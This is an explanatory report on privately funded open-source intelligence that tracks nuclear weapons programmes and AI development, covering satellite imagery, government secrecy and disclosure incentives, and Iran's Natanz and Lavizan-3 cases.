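# Donor-funded open-source monitoring of weapons programmes and AI progress

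## Who watches weapons and AI from public sources

In the summer of 2021, American researchers used commercial satellite images to find three missile silo fields under construction in northern China, with room for 320 silos. Korda (2026) writes in *Eyes in the Sky* that US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, quickly confirmed the find.

Matt Korda, one of those researchers, works for the Federation of American Scientists, a private organisation that counts the world's nuclear weapons from public material. Several such groups follow the nuclear programmes of states. In recent years a few others have begun to follow the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by similar means, estimating how much computing a company used to train a model or looking for new data centres in overhead images. Foundations and private donors pay for much of the work. According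 to Defense One's *Today, Everyone’s a Nuclear Spy*, 17 major groups or players track illicit nuclear activity. The field also includes a coin dealer in Tennessee who maps North Korea as a hobby.

### Open-source, unclassified, checkable

These groups practise open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is analysis built only on material anyone may lawfully obtain, free or for a price. Spy agencies do it too. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American agencies, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) define it in their *IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026* (2024) as intelligence "derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" that serves a specific intelligence need. This definition does not cover what happens to the results. An agency may apply classified methods to public material and keep the result for its own government,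 whereas a private group uses open methods and publishes. Al-Sayed (2024) draws this distinction between state and non-state practice in *Citizen Monitoring and the Entrenchment of the Nuclear Order*.

An unclassified finding is not always one that outsiders can check. "Unclassified" means that no secrecy rule stops anyone from reading it. A checkable finding is published with its sources and method, so a stranger can repeat the work. In 2010 the Obama administration declassified the size of the American nuclear stockpile, 5,113 warheads, but nobody outside the government could recount them. Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris had just finished their own estimate of 5,100. Korda describes the kind of material behind such estimates: budget papers, treaty data, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images. A sceptic can go through that material and dispute it piece by piece. The official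 figure showed how good the private estimate was, even though outsiders couldn't check the official figure itself. The match is good evidence that the method works for the United States, which leaves extensive records, but weaker evidence that it works for states that leave almost none.

Findings from public sources can be wrong even though others can check them. *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (Pabian, 2015) describes how people mistook a cotton mill in Syria for a uranium enrichment plant, and the round foundation of an Iranian hotel for the beginnings of a reactor. Other analysts could expose both mistakes because they could look at the same sites.

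Reproducing a finding also takes money and skill. The Federation of American Scientists estimates in *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts* that a newcomer may need years to become competent. Imagery companies also vet their customers, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023), so someone who wants to check a claim may need a company's approval before buying images. Federal News Network reported that ODNI set rules in December 2024 for how American intelligence agencies cite public and commercial information, but citations in classified papers help only readers with a clearance.

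### Three kinds of material

Companies such as Planet Labs, Vantor (formerly Maxar) and Airbus sell or give out satellite pictures, known as commercial imagery. The pictures show roads, spoil heaps, fences, power lines, cooling equipment and anything else in the open, but not what happens under a roof or inside a mountain. Analysts always have to infer a building's purpose.

Work on Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, shows what analysts can and cannot infer from images. Analysts laid a coarse thermal image from September 2014 over a sharper photograph and noticed a warm patch at one corner of the uranium enrichment plant. They found two banks of three cooling units each in finer pictures of that corner. A picture from January 2014 showed white deposits beside both banks, apparently cooling vapour that had frozen as it came out, and Pabian concluded that both might already have been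 running that winter. The analysts therefore had a fair indication that the plant was working, but they could not see how much uranium it enriched or to what level. The CIA had the same problem with its spy satellites in the Cold War. Pabian quotes an article in the agency's own journal that attributes "significant intelligence gaps" about the Soviet nuclear complex to concealment and a lack of reliable sources on the ground.

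Trade and company records fill some of those gaps. Customs declarations, shipping data, company registers and court files can show who sold a machine, who carried it and who owns the firm that bought it. But these records can be false, as when a smuggler writes "spare parts" on a customs form, and many countries don't publish records of individual shipments. Even proof that a machine was delivered doesn't establish whether or how it was used.

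Publicly available commercial information can also help disprove an accusation. In 2015 an Iranian opposition group claimed that a company in Tehran was hiding a nuclear facility in its basement. Within a week, according to Defense One, a team under Jeffrey Lewis at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies had refuted the claim. The company made secure identity documents and had staff on LinkedIn. The photograph of a lead door, presented as proof of radioactive material, came from a commercial Iranian website, and satellite images from the period of the alleged construction showed no building work.

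Technical disclosures are what the builders themselves publish: scientific papers, chip specifications, the reports AI companies release with new models, official speeches and propaganda films. For AI, they matter more than pictures. If a company says how many chips it used and for how long, an analyst can estimate the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. But builders choose what to disclose and can stop. David Schmerler, an analyst at the Martin Center, once used objects visible in an official photograph to measure a North Korean nuclear device and locate the building it stood in. The next warhead photograph was taken in an otherwise empty room, though Defense One leaves open whether his work was the reason.

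### What a pixel shows

The resolution of a satellite image is the width on the ground of one pixel. Planet's *What Are the Core Characteristics of Satellite Imagery Resolution?* explains that at three-metre resolution, each pixel covers a square three metres on each side. The number of pixels covering an object grows with the square of the improvement in resolution, so a one-metre image has nine times as many pixels on the same object as a three-metre image.

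Take a building 75 metres by 25, the size Pabian gives for a suspected nuclear waste store near Anarak in Iran.

- **10 metres.** About 19 pixels cover the building, enough to notice that something pale and oblong has appeared in the desert. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites give such pictures away, and SkyFi, which sells imagery, recommends this range for land cover and large environmental changes.
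- **3 metres.** The building gets about 210 pixels. Its outline is clear, and so are new roads and large excavations. A car is still smaller than a single pixel.
- **1 metre.** Nearly 1,900 pixels. An analyst can spot an aircraft on a runway but cannot name the type, in Korda's example.
- **30 centimetres.** Some 20,800 pixels. Maxar says that a viewer can tell pickup trucks from saloons and convertibles. Pabian thought that this might be enough to tell apart different types of the cylinders that hold uranium for enrichment.

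Analysts who do not yet know where to look must search huge areas, and *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications*, in Trajectory Magazine, points to the cost of doing that with high-resolution images. So they search coarser images first and buy sharper ones of the places that look unusual. Sensors and Systems reported that the first of the Chinese silo fields turned up in Planet's continuous stream of images.

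How often a satellite passes matters as much as how sharp its images are. Korda writes that some fleets now photograph the whole globe every day at 50 centimetres. That looks overstated. The Planet fleet that Pabian described as able to cover the Earth daily worked at about three metres, and sharper satellites mostly photograph what customers order. Moric (2022), in *Capabilities of Commercial Satellite Earth Observation Systems and Applications for Nuclear Verification*, simulated 300 systems with a resolution of 5 metres or better as one fleet and found that it could image the suspected Chinese missile fields every few hours. Al-Sayed notes that such figures assume every satellite takes pictures all the time, with no paying customers ahead in the queue and no pauses to save the battery.

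Synthetic aperture radar can image the ground through cloud and in darkness, which an ordinary camera cannot do. The satellite sends out radar pulses as it flies and records the echoes, which a computer combines into one image. If the satellite later repeats the same path, analysts can compare the two sets of echoes to find ground that has changed, even a dirt road that heavy vehicles have churned up.

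### The groups and the agencies

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group led by the physicist David Albright, published commercial satellite pictures of Iran's Natanz enrichment site in 2002, while international inspectors were negotiating access. In *Commercial Satellite Imagery Analysis for Countering Nuclear Proliferation*, Albright, Burkhard and Lach list North Korea, Iran, India, Pakistan and Israel among the countries whose programmes such work can illuminate. They also say the institute has affected government policy, though this is the institute's assessment of its own work. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), founded in 1945 by Manhattan Project veterans, regularly publishes estimates of every country's nuclear arsenal. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), part of the Middlebury Institute in California, combines satellite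 pictures with 3-D models and close analysis of propaganda footage.

Open Nuclear Network, in Vienna, monitors nuclear sites and missile activity. *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification* (2024), by its analysts Shin, Richard and colleagues, covers test sites in North Korea, Russia, China and the United States. Open Nuclear Network credits a British Foreign Office programme with supporting that project, so donors are not the only funders of this work. C4ADS, a non-profit in Washington, traces smuggling and sanctions evasion through trade and company records. Epoch AI, a research non-profit, estimates the training compute of AI models and tracks the data centres that supply it.

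State bodies also do monitoring. Intelligence agencies use national technical means (a state's own satellites and sensors for watching other states), agents and intercepted messages. They publish little of what they collect, partly to protect how they collect it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), also in Vienna, runs safeguards, the inspections and accounting it uses to check that nuclear material is not going into weapons. It has had its own satellite imagery unit since 2001.

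The agencies for AI are much younger. The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, inside the Commerce Department, does similar testing by agreement with companies. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act and can demand documents from them. Unlike the IAEA, none of the three has a treaty right to send inspectors into another country's sites.

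### Rotblat's citizens and the price of a picture

In 1946, before there were satellites, the physicist Leo Szilard raised the idea that private individuals should help verify disarmament. Joseph Rotblat, who had worked on the American bomb and later co-founded the Pugwash movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, revived the idea in 1992 and called it "societal verification".

In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) thought that a verification system that works 90 to 95 per cent of the time is generally good enough for arms other than nuclear weapons. Under a treaty that abolishes nuclear weapons, he argued, a state that hid even a handful could blackmail everyone else, so the error must be close to zero, and he did not believe instruments would achieve that. He wanted the treaty to oblige every member to pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report violations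 to an international authority. Scientists would keep a register of colleagues with the relevant skills and watch for those who changed jobs or stopped publishing, and for unusual purchases of equipment.

As evidence that people would inform on their own government, Rotblat relied on a 1958 poll in six countries. At least half of those interviewed in each country said they would. But it is easy to say so to a pollster, and all six countries were democracies. Rotblat conceded that reporting would be harder under a dictatorship and that hoaxes could overwhelm the system. A proposal to include a "Rotblat clause" in the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons failed.

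Today's groups are at best loosely related to this scheme. Rotblat defined societal verification as everything other than technological verification, and he counted aerial reconnaissance as technological. More important, his citizens report on their own state. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian see a "family resemblance" between the groups and his idea, but note that most of the groups are in the United States and Western Europe and look mainly at countries their governments already distrust. A suspicion leads to pictures, the pictures to headlines, and the headlines to calls for an investigation, which raises new suspicions. The criticism has merit, though it fits some groups better than others. FAS, for example, also counts American warheads. William Arkin, a US Army veteran, was closer to what Rotblat had in mind than most people who now study Iran. In 1978 he began to piece together the locations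 of secret American weapons sites from congressional testimony and declassified papers.

Cheaper satellite images did more than any treaty to make this work practical. The first Landsat satellite, which the US government launched in 1972, had a resolution of 80 metres, and France's SPOT-1 reached 10 metres in 1986. Commercial images have since become sharper and cheaper than researchers predicted in 1990, when they expected resolution to stop at about one metre and images to cost too much for all but a few buyers. In early 2000 only one commercial satellite, Ikonos, took pictures sharper than two metres. By 2015 Pabian counted nearly 30 with a resolution of two metres or better, the best of them at 31 centimetres. An archived image had once cost $3,000 to $4,000, but by 2015 one company charged as little as $350 for 25 square kilometres, a phone app sold some single square kilometres for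 $10, and Google Earth offered many images free. Korda still calls the images analysts need prohibitively expensive for individuals, which is one reason the work is concentrated in organisations with grants.

Private groups can do this monitoring, but that doesn't show that governments publish too little evidence for outsiders to check. Korda reports that diplomats and policymakers are frustrated by over-classification in their own countries. Yet Strategic Command confirmed the silo fields so quickly that it presumably knew of them already, and the value of the find lay in what everyone else learned. The IAEA has been analysing satellite images for 25 years, and Britain, the United States and the EU now have offices for AI. Donors could reasonably leave the work to these state bodies if the bodies published findings that outsiders could reproduce.

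## Why governments publish less evidence than they hold

In 1978 American intelligence found clear signs that Pakistan had misled Washington about a secret nuclear weapons programme. Officials accepted in internal debates that publishing the evidence would help other countries obstruct and punish Pakistan, but the United States did not publish it. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson cite this as one of several cases in which a government withheld evidence that would have served its own declared aims.

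Governments may publish less evidence than they hold for at least five reasons. Publishing may expose the source. Officials risk punishment for releasing a secret but seldom for keeping one. A public finding may force the government to act, or upset its diplomacy. The evidence may embarrass the government itself. And most of the benefit may go to foreigners and the general public, whom an intelligence agency does not serve. All five can be true at once, but they call for different remedies. A government that is only protecting its source could publish more as soon as it had a source it didn't mind exposing, but a new source wouldn't help if the agency withholds evidence because the benefit goes to people it doesn't serve.

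### Sources and methods

Publishing intelligence often reveals how a government got it. If the government quotes an intercepted phone call, the speaker changes phones. If it repeats something that only six people knew, one of them may go to prison or die. A satellite picture shows the other side that someone is watching a site, and roughly how well.

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that this deters states that want to reveal another state's violations. Their book divides the dilemma into two quantities. "Incrimination benefits" are what a state gains by showing that another has broken a rule, or that it has kept the rule itself. "Adaptation costs" are the harm it suffers when others change their behaviour in response. If either is close to zero, the choice is easy. For example, a country that cannot afford to move its plant underground can do little if it learns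 that a satellite is overhead.

In October 1962, President Kennedy released U-2 spy plane photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, accepting the risk that the Soviets would learn from them how to hide weapons better. The pictures built support for him at home and discredited a Soviet pledge not to put offensive weapons in the Americas. A CIA memo of March 1963 complained that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

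Carnegie and Carson see two problems with the compromise of publishing a conclusion without the details. Other governments and inspectors often need the details to act on the claim. The accuser also nearly always has a stake in the outcome, so an audience that cannot see the evidence has reason to suspect manipulation. According to Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*, allies in the Middle East, Germany and Japan complained in public after Washington made claims without disclosing details.

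A government can share raw intelligence with only its close allies, but they may not be the governments it needs to convince. Carnegie and Carson give the example of the IAEA's board, where the United States might trust Britain and Australia with the intelligence but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

Carnegie and Carson's remedy is a third party that can keep secrets. A state gives its evidence to an international body in confidence, and the body checks it and publishes its conclusion without the sensitive parts. To test this, they collected data on the intelligence that states had passed to the IAEA. They found that as the agency became better at protecting secrets, states shared more and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. This is decent evidence that confidentiality matters, but the IAEA also gained wider inspection powers in the 1990s, and the Cold War had just ended,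 so it is hard to say how much of the change came from better confidentiality.

If governments share intelligence with inspectors rather than publish it, outsiders have to trust the inspectors instead of the governments. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, calls intelligence sharing critical to arms control despite the risks to both the agencies and the inspectors. One risk is that the inspectors repeat something false. The Associated Press published a document as a sign that Iran was working on a bomb, but a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012) argued that it could not strengthen that case because nobody outside knew enough about it. The commentary said the document mattered because it appeared while the IAEA, which had come to rely less on its own inspections, was debating how to judge whether states were complying.

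Commercial imagery should ease the dilemma, because a government can expose a site with a picture anyone could buy, without putting its secret cameras at risk. Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues note in *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age* that private groups' analysis, if it uses no classified data, is easier to share with allies "and even adversaries". But the choice of site can still reveal a source. If Washington published a commercial picture of one unmarked warehouse among thousands, the owner would guess that someone had told the US about it. When a site is already well known, protecting sources is a much weaker excuse, and a government that stays silent probably has some other reason.

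### Leaks, sanctions and other countries' bombs

One reason is fear of punishment. In 1984 Samuel Loring Morison, an analyst for the US Navy, gave a British defence magazine three spy-satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction. A court sentenced him to two years in prison. An official who leaves a harmless picture classified runs no comparable risk. *First an Inch, then a Mile*, a paper from the Israeli research institute INSS, recounts how a press article attributing an explosion at an Iranian centrifuge plant to Israel led Avigdor Liberman, a former defence minister, to accuse a senior intelligence official of the leak. Fear of prison or a damaged career explains why lower-ranking officials are cautious, but not why a president, who can declassify almost anything, would stay silent about another country's bomb.

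Presidents have other reasons to withhold evidence of a weapons programme. Under American laws of the 1970s, a public finding that a country was seeking nuclear weapons raised the possibility of sanctions, even if the country was a friend. A finding may also frighten that country's neighbours into seeking weapons of their own. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) models this second danger.

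The model has three states. One, the enforcer, can see what the other two are doing. State A may start a secret weapons programme, and the enforcer then decides whether to expose it. If the enforcer exposes it, A either gives up the programme or accepts punishment and carries on. State B knows only what the enforcer reveals, and decides whether to arm too.

In slightly simplified notation, B's choice depends on four quantities. Ω is the value B places on one more state keeping the rule, b is its net gain from having the bomb, d is the extra security the bomb gives it if A is armed, and μ is the probability, in B's eyes, that A is armed. B stays out as long as

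Ω > b + μd

Exposure that fails to stop A raises μ to 1. So if Ω lies between b and b + d, B will arm once it is certain about A but may hold back while it only suspects. The enforcer wants as many states as possible to keep the rule. Hiding a violation costs it a small amount, s, partly because someone may find out later. If each state that stays out is worth one point, the enforcer's payoffs are:

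| Situation | Expose | Hide |
|---|---|---|
| A would give up its programme | 2 | 1 − s |
| A would carry on, and B would arm only if it knew | 0 | 1 − s |
| A would carry on, and B would stay out regardless | 1 | 1 − s |
| A would carry on, and B would arm regardless | 0 | −s |

Hiding is better only in the second row.

Carnegie and Carson then compared the model with declassified American records and other histories of 13 nuclear programmes active after 1967. They concluded that the United States had hidden five: Israel's, India's, Pakistan's, South Africa's, and Iraq's before 1990. In all five, American officials doubted that they could reverse the programme and feared that other countries would follow.

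Israel is the best documented of these cases. By 1969 US officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, saw no way to make Israel give it up, and officials feared that Egypt and Syria would turn to Moscow for nuclear protection. That summer Kissinger wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". In September Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep Israel's nuclear status secret.

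The United States handled South Korea differently. American officials learned of the country's nuclear weapons programme in 1975 and thought they could stop it, because South Korea depended on American trade, loans and troops. They warned possible suppliers, let newspapers have parts of the story and threatened to cut $225 million a year in military aid. South Korea suspended the programme in December 1976.

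All 13 cases fit the theory, although Carnegie and Carson concede that the Pakistan case has more than one sufficient explanation. I would not put too much weight on a perfect fit across so few cases, especially as the evidence for what officials expected often comes from the same records as the evidence for what they did.

The theory does explain differences within the same period, since Washington publicised the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes while hiding India's and Israel's. But it defines publicity to include telling other governments in private and authorising leaks to newspapers, so even a "publicised" programme may have left outsiders with nothing to check.

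Hiding violations also becomes less effective with use. Once countries learn that the enforcer sometimes does this, its silence reassures them less, μ rises, and some may arm on suspicion alone. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced and that the US government had kept quiet about it. Carnegie and Carson think that episode may be part of why states then gave the IAEA more power.

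### Embarrassment, and who benefits

A government may also hide evidence because the evidence would embarrass it. Carnegie and Carson considered whether Washington concealed programmes it was powerless to stop, and found little support for the idea. The United States publicised the Brazilian and Argentine programmes without expecting to end them, and the documents contain almost no discussion of humiliation. But officials rarely write down that they are hiding something to avoid embarrassment. In Israel's case, there was a related worry that the world would blame Washington for letting the Israelis build a bomb. Embarrassment may therefore explain particular cases, but there is less evidence for it than for the fear of other countries' reactions.

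The last explanation is that published evidence is what economists call a public good. One person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and nobody can confine it to those who paid. The agency that releases a picture uses its own staff to clear it and alone risks losing the source. Much of the benefit goes to people with no say over the agency's budget, such as a diplomat in Accra or a newspaper reader in Seoul. An agency that counts only what its own ministers gain will therefore publish less than would be best for everyone overall.

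The public-goods argument can't be the whole explanation, because governments supply public goods all the time. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* points out that the US government gives away Landsat pictures and in 1995 released images from its early Corona spy satellites. Landsat, however, is a civilian programme meant to serve the public, and the Corona pictures were more than 20 years old, so old that releasing them did the agencies little harm. The argument is most convincing for recent intelligence held by an agency with a single customer. It does not prove that donors will fill the gap, since each donor can also wait for another to pay, though a foundation is freer than a government to count benefits to foreigners as a reason to spend.

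### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In September 2002 President Bush told the United Nations that Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it in a tube at high speed, so the purchase could have been evidence of a weapons programme. Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, had said on television that the tubes were "only really suited" to such programmes.

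Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed. They thought the tubes were more likely to be for artillery rockets, which Iraq already made with bodies of the same 81-millimetre diameter. The Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's group, made these doubts public the same month. It argued that the purchases did not prove that Iraq had a working centrifuge plant or was close to a weapon, though it did not rule out that Iraq had nuclear ambitions.

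Colin Powell, the secretary of state, cited the tubes in his case to the Security Council in February 2003, but admitted that experts disagreed about them. On 7 March the head of the IAEA reported that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq wanted them for anything other than rockets. The invasion began on 20 March. The official case for it rested on suspected weapons of mass destruction, including nuclear weapons, according to the political science blog Duck of Minerva. American investigators later concluded that the tubes had been for rockets.

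The public doubts did not stop the war, and they drew a good deal on specialists inside the government, so the episode was not much of a victory for outside analysis over official secrecy. The episode's effect on trust lasted longer. According to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, the unfounded American and British allegations gave private analysts another reason to take up open-source research.

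### What a checkable image adds

An invented example shows how much a government's reputation can matter. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain building is a secret enrichment plant, and a government then announces that it is. She thinks there is a 90% chance the government would make this claim if it were true and, because the government dislikes the country in question, a 50% chance it would do so if the claim were false.

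Of 100 such buildings, 20 would be plants, and the government would accuse 18 of them. It would also accuse 40 of the 80 that are not plants. Since 18 of the 58 accused buildings would be plants, the announcement raises her estimate of the probability that the building is a plant from 20% to 31%.

Now suppose that instead of the announcement she sees a satellite image showing a particular arrangement of cooling units and power lines. This arrangement appears at 90% of enrichment plants and 5% of other buildings. Among the same 100 buildings, 18 plants and four others have it, so the chance that the building in the image is a plant is 18 out of 22, or 82%.

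Both kinds of evidence turn up equally often when the accusation is true, but not when it is false. If the sceptic thought the government made false accusations only 5% of the time, its word alone would also bring her confidence in the accusation to 82%, which is why a trusted inspectorate can persuade people without showing them everything. The image's value depends on how well the analyst knows other buildings. If the feature appears at 30% of ordinary factories, the image brings her confidence to only 43%. Publishing the image lets other analysts argue about how common the feature is.

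### The case for secrecy

Some of this secrecy is plainly justified, because publishing evidence can get an agent killed or expose a phone tap that might otherwise have stayed useful for years. Kissinger's silence about Israel may even have kept other countries from seeking the bomb, though this can't be tested. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* objects on democratic grounds that withholding information to protect private diplomacy asks citizens to give up basic rights and accept rule by guardians. That objection is stronger when the silence lasts for decades than when it lasts a few months during a negotiation.

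Private groups also make agencies' work harder when they publish. Defense One reports signs that the detail on Google Earth led China to hide military sites better, which makes them harder for everyone to watch. In 2011 a Georgetown University professor and his students wrongly suggested that China was hiding thousands more warheads in tunnels than American intelligence had estimated. The claim prompted congressional hearings, and officials had to recheck estimates that had been right.

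Ulrich and colleagues add that governments can still discover far more than private groups, and that only the parties to an agreement can decide whether someone has broken it. The second point is true of the legal decision, but it doesn't mean everyone else should have to take the evidence for that decision on trust.

Governments do disclose intelligence when they want to, some of them through regular publications. In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US government released estimates of Russian troop numbers and warned of plans to stage a pretext for war. When a reporter asked for evidence that Russia meant to fake a video of an attack, the State Department's spokesman offered little beyond the government's own statement. Commercial satellite pictures let anyone see the troops and vehicles near the border, but they could not show what President Putin intended.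 For that, the public had to rely mostly on the US government's word. The US government was right about the invasion, although French military intelligence had thought it unlikely. The episode shows that a government can release fresh intelligence quickly if it sees enough advantage in doing so, but that what it releases may not include evidence outsiders can check.

### Three predictions

If governments really hold back evidence they could publish, three things should be true of the cases that follow.

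If officials first learned of a site from a private group, they had nothing to withhold, and the group was making up for a gap in intelligence. This is more likely with AI, where companies build the systems and the state agencies are new. Who knew first is hard to establish, because officials have reason to claim afterwards that they already knew.

If states stay silent to protect secrets, we would expect a state to confirm a finding long after it learned of the site. A quick confirmation after a private group has published, such as Strategic Command's confirmation of the Chinese silos, fits this prediction because the state has less to protect by staying silent once the secret is out. An official release before any private one would count against it.

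Finally, public evidence should have changed what others could say. A diplomat could cite it in a meeting, an inspector could ask about it, or a government without spy satellites could use it to dispute what a larger ally had told it. If nobody said anything new, the group added little, even if it was right and the state had said nothing publicly for years.

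## Iran's nuclear sites, from Natanz in 2002 to the strikes of 2025 and 2026

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington that Iran was secretly building two nuclear sites, near Natanz and Arak. The NCRI is affiliated with the People's Mujahideen, a guerrilla movement opposed to the Iranian government. According to Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002), the NCRI described Natanz as a nuclear fuel production plant with a research laboratory, and Arak as a heavy water plant. The Arms Control Association reported that a State Department spokesman declined to comment because the allegations involved intelligence matters.

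The National Council of Resistance of Iran identified the right sites and got many details right. Its fuller account from that December, *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002), describes two halls at Natanz of nearly 2.5 hectares each, eight metres underground behind thick concrete. But the group mistook the site for a plant that turns uranium into reactor fuel. Iran was building an enrichment plant, which can also make material for bombs.

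### Reading Natanz from above

The Institute for Science and International Security, David Albright's group, used the NCRI's rough directions to search the archive of DigitalGlobe, an American satellite company, and found a picture of Natanz taken on 16 September 2002. On 12 December the Institute released that picture and one of Arak, and CNN broadcast them.

Arak was the easier site to identify. A heavy-water plant concentrates deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, by passing water and hydrogen sulphide gas through tall outdoor columns. The NCRI had described several such columns, 48 metres high. The Institute for Science and International Security (2002) judged from the photograph alone that Arak was a heavy-water plant under construction. Some reactors need heavy water, but the Institute knew of none in Iran that needed enough to justify the plant, so it suspected Iran was also building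 a new reactor.

At that stage, Natanz was mostly large holes with concrete in them. The Institute thought it was "possibly" an enrichment plant, most likely one using centrifuges, and probably not a fuel plant. It based this on the photograph and on "other sources" that it did not name, so outsiders could repeat only part of the work.

By March 2003 the Institute had a second picture, taken that February, and Albright and Hinderstein (2003) described the site in more detail in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*. The two main halls each measured about 190 metres by 170 and had very thick walls. A road that ran down into the ground in the September picture was mostly covered by February, and the shape of its entrance seemed to protect the plant from a direct bomb hit. They concluded that Iran had put the halls underground to survive an air attack. A fenced compound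 nearby held six white-roofed buildings with no skylights or exhausts on their main roofs. They identified these as centrifuge workshops and a pilot plant, though by then they also knew what IAEA officials had seen inside three weeks earlier.

They estimated the plant's capacity from its floor area. The halls covered about 60,000 square metres, which they thought would hold some 50,000 centrifuges at roughly one square metre each. They assumed that each machine could do up to 5 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year:

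50,000 × 5 = 250,000 units a year

The reactors Iran said it wanted would need about 600,000 units a year, so the size of the plant fitted Iran's claim that it would make reactor fuel. But 10,000 units, or 4% of the plant's capacity, would be enough to make highly enriched uranium for three bombs a year. The floor area therefore couldn't show what Iran intended, and it didn't predict how many machines Iran would install. By June 2025 the underground plant held just over 18,400, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Post Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* (2025).

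### What Washington already knew

American intelligence had suspected Natanz well before the NCRI's press conference. In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), Jeffrey Lewis quotes a December 2002 report by Mark Hibbs, a journalist at the trade publication *NuclearFuel*. Hibbs wrote that American analysts had been studying both sites for about a year, using spy satellite images and information about Iran's purchases. He also reported that the United States had given the IAEA the exact coordinates about six months earlier, and that the agency had assigned a few staff to work on commercial satellite images. Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012), in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006*, also write that the American briefing came before the press conference, by nearly three months.

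This account is fairly well supported. Lewis notes that Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, confirmed the timing to the Associated Press that December. John Negroponte, a later director of national intelligence, credited Iranian opponents of the regime with the discovery, but Lewis (2007) points out in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* that Negroponte did not hold that post in 2002.

It is harder to say whether officials steered the disclosure. Lewis thinks someone leaked the American findings to the NCRI, which then garbled them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran, 2002-05* reports a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence supplied the evidence. Either account is plausible, since the NCRI knew a lot about the buildings and little about their purpose, but neither offers proof.

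Albright says the decision to publish the December pictures was his own. In FDD's *Assessing the U.S. Strikes on Iranian Nuclear Facilities* (2025), a podcast from a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on Iran, he says Iran kept putting off the inspectors until the delay "just got ridiculous". He also says ElBaradei's office was nervous beforehand and thanked him afterwards. The Institute also had confidential sources, and CNN's *Is Iran Getting Ready to Build Nuclear Weapons?* (2002) cited American officials on what the pictures showed. Officials may well have helped with the identification, but that would not mean they directed the release.

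In August the State Department refused to discuss Natanz. After commercial images of the site were published, its spokesman, Richard Boucher, told reporters that Iran "clearly intended to harden and bury that facility", in remarks recorded by the Acronym Institute. He explicitly based his argument on the images, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Iranian Enrichment Facility at Natanz* (2004). The change is what one would expect if the government had been protecting its sources.

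The effect on the inspections is less clear. Iran had just cancelled a visit by ElBaradei when the Institute published, but the Institute also reported that the IAEA expected the visit in February 2003, and it took place that month. The pictures may have made another postponement awkward, as Albright believes, though they didn't obviously bring the date forward.

On 21 February senior IAEA officials saw about 160 centrifuges running without uranium in the pilot plant, and parts for another 1,000. Overhead photographs could not have shown either. Under its existing safeguards agreement, Iran did not have to declare a new plant until six months before bringing in nuclear material, so building Natanz in secret did not in itself prove a violation. The investigation that followed established violations. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council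 in 2006, according to Iran Watch.

### Lavizan-3

The NCRI's success in 2002 won it attention for later claims. Al Arabiya's *Dissidents unveil new secret Iran nuclear site* (2010) reported that opposition figures citing the NCRI's network of sources had alleged another enrichment site in the mountains near Tehran, but that the Pentagon and the Institute were sceptical. In 2013 the movement alleged yet another site. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted that the movement had not identified any specific nuclear purpose for it.

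In February 2015, as negotiators worked on a deal to limit Iran's nuclear programme, the NCRI claimed that Iran was testing advanced centrifuges in underground laboratories in Tehran. It called the site Lavizan-3 and said it was built between 2004 and 2008, according to Naharnet's *Iran Opposition Unveils 'Secret' Tehran Nuclear Site*. The site belonged to Matiran, the identity-document maker that Lewis's team at the Martin Center cleared of suspicion. The rebuttal is a good example of how to assess such a site, because the team knew what Iran's real enrichment plants looked like.

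Builders usually make a large underground hall by digging a pit, putting up the building inside it and covering it with earth. Lewis notes in *Overview* that Google Earth had 30 pictures of the Matiran site, seven from the years of the alleged construction, and none showed such a pit. In *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*, Baxter (2015) checked winter pictures for bare patches, since warm air from an underground plant should melt the snow above it, and found none.

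| What a large underground plant needs | Known Iranian plants | The Lavizan-3 site |
|---|---|---|
| A large excavation | Halls in open pits at Natanz in 2002 | No digging in pictures from 2004 to 2008 |
| Plenty of electricity | A big switching station at Natanz | No substation or high-voltage line |
| Fresh air | Ventilation structures at Fordow | No vents and no melted snow |
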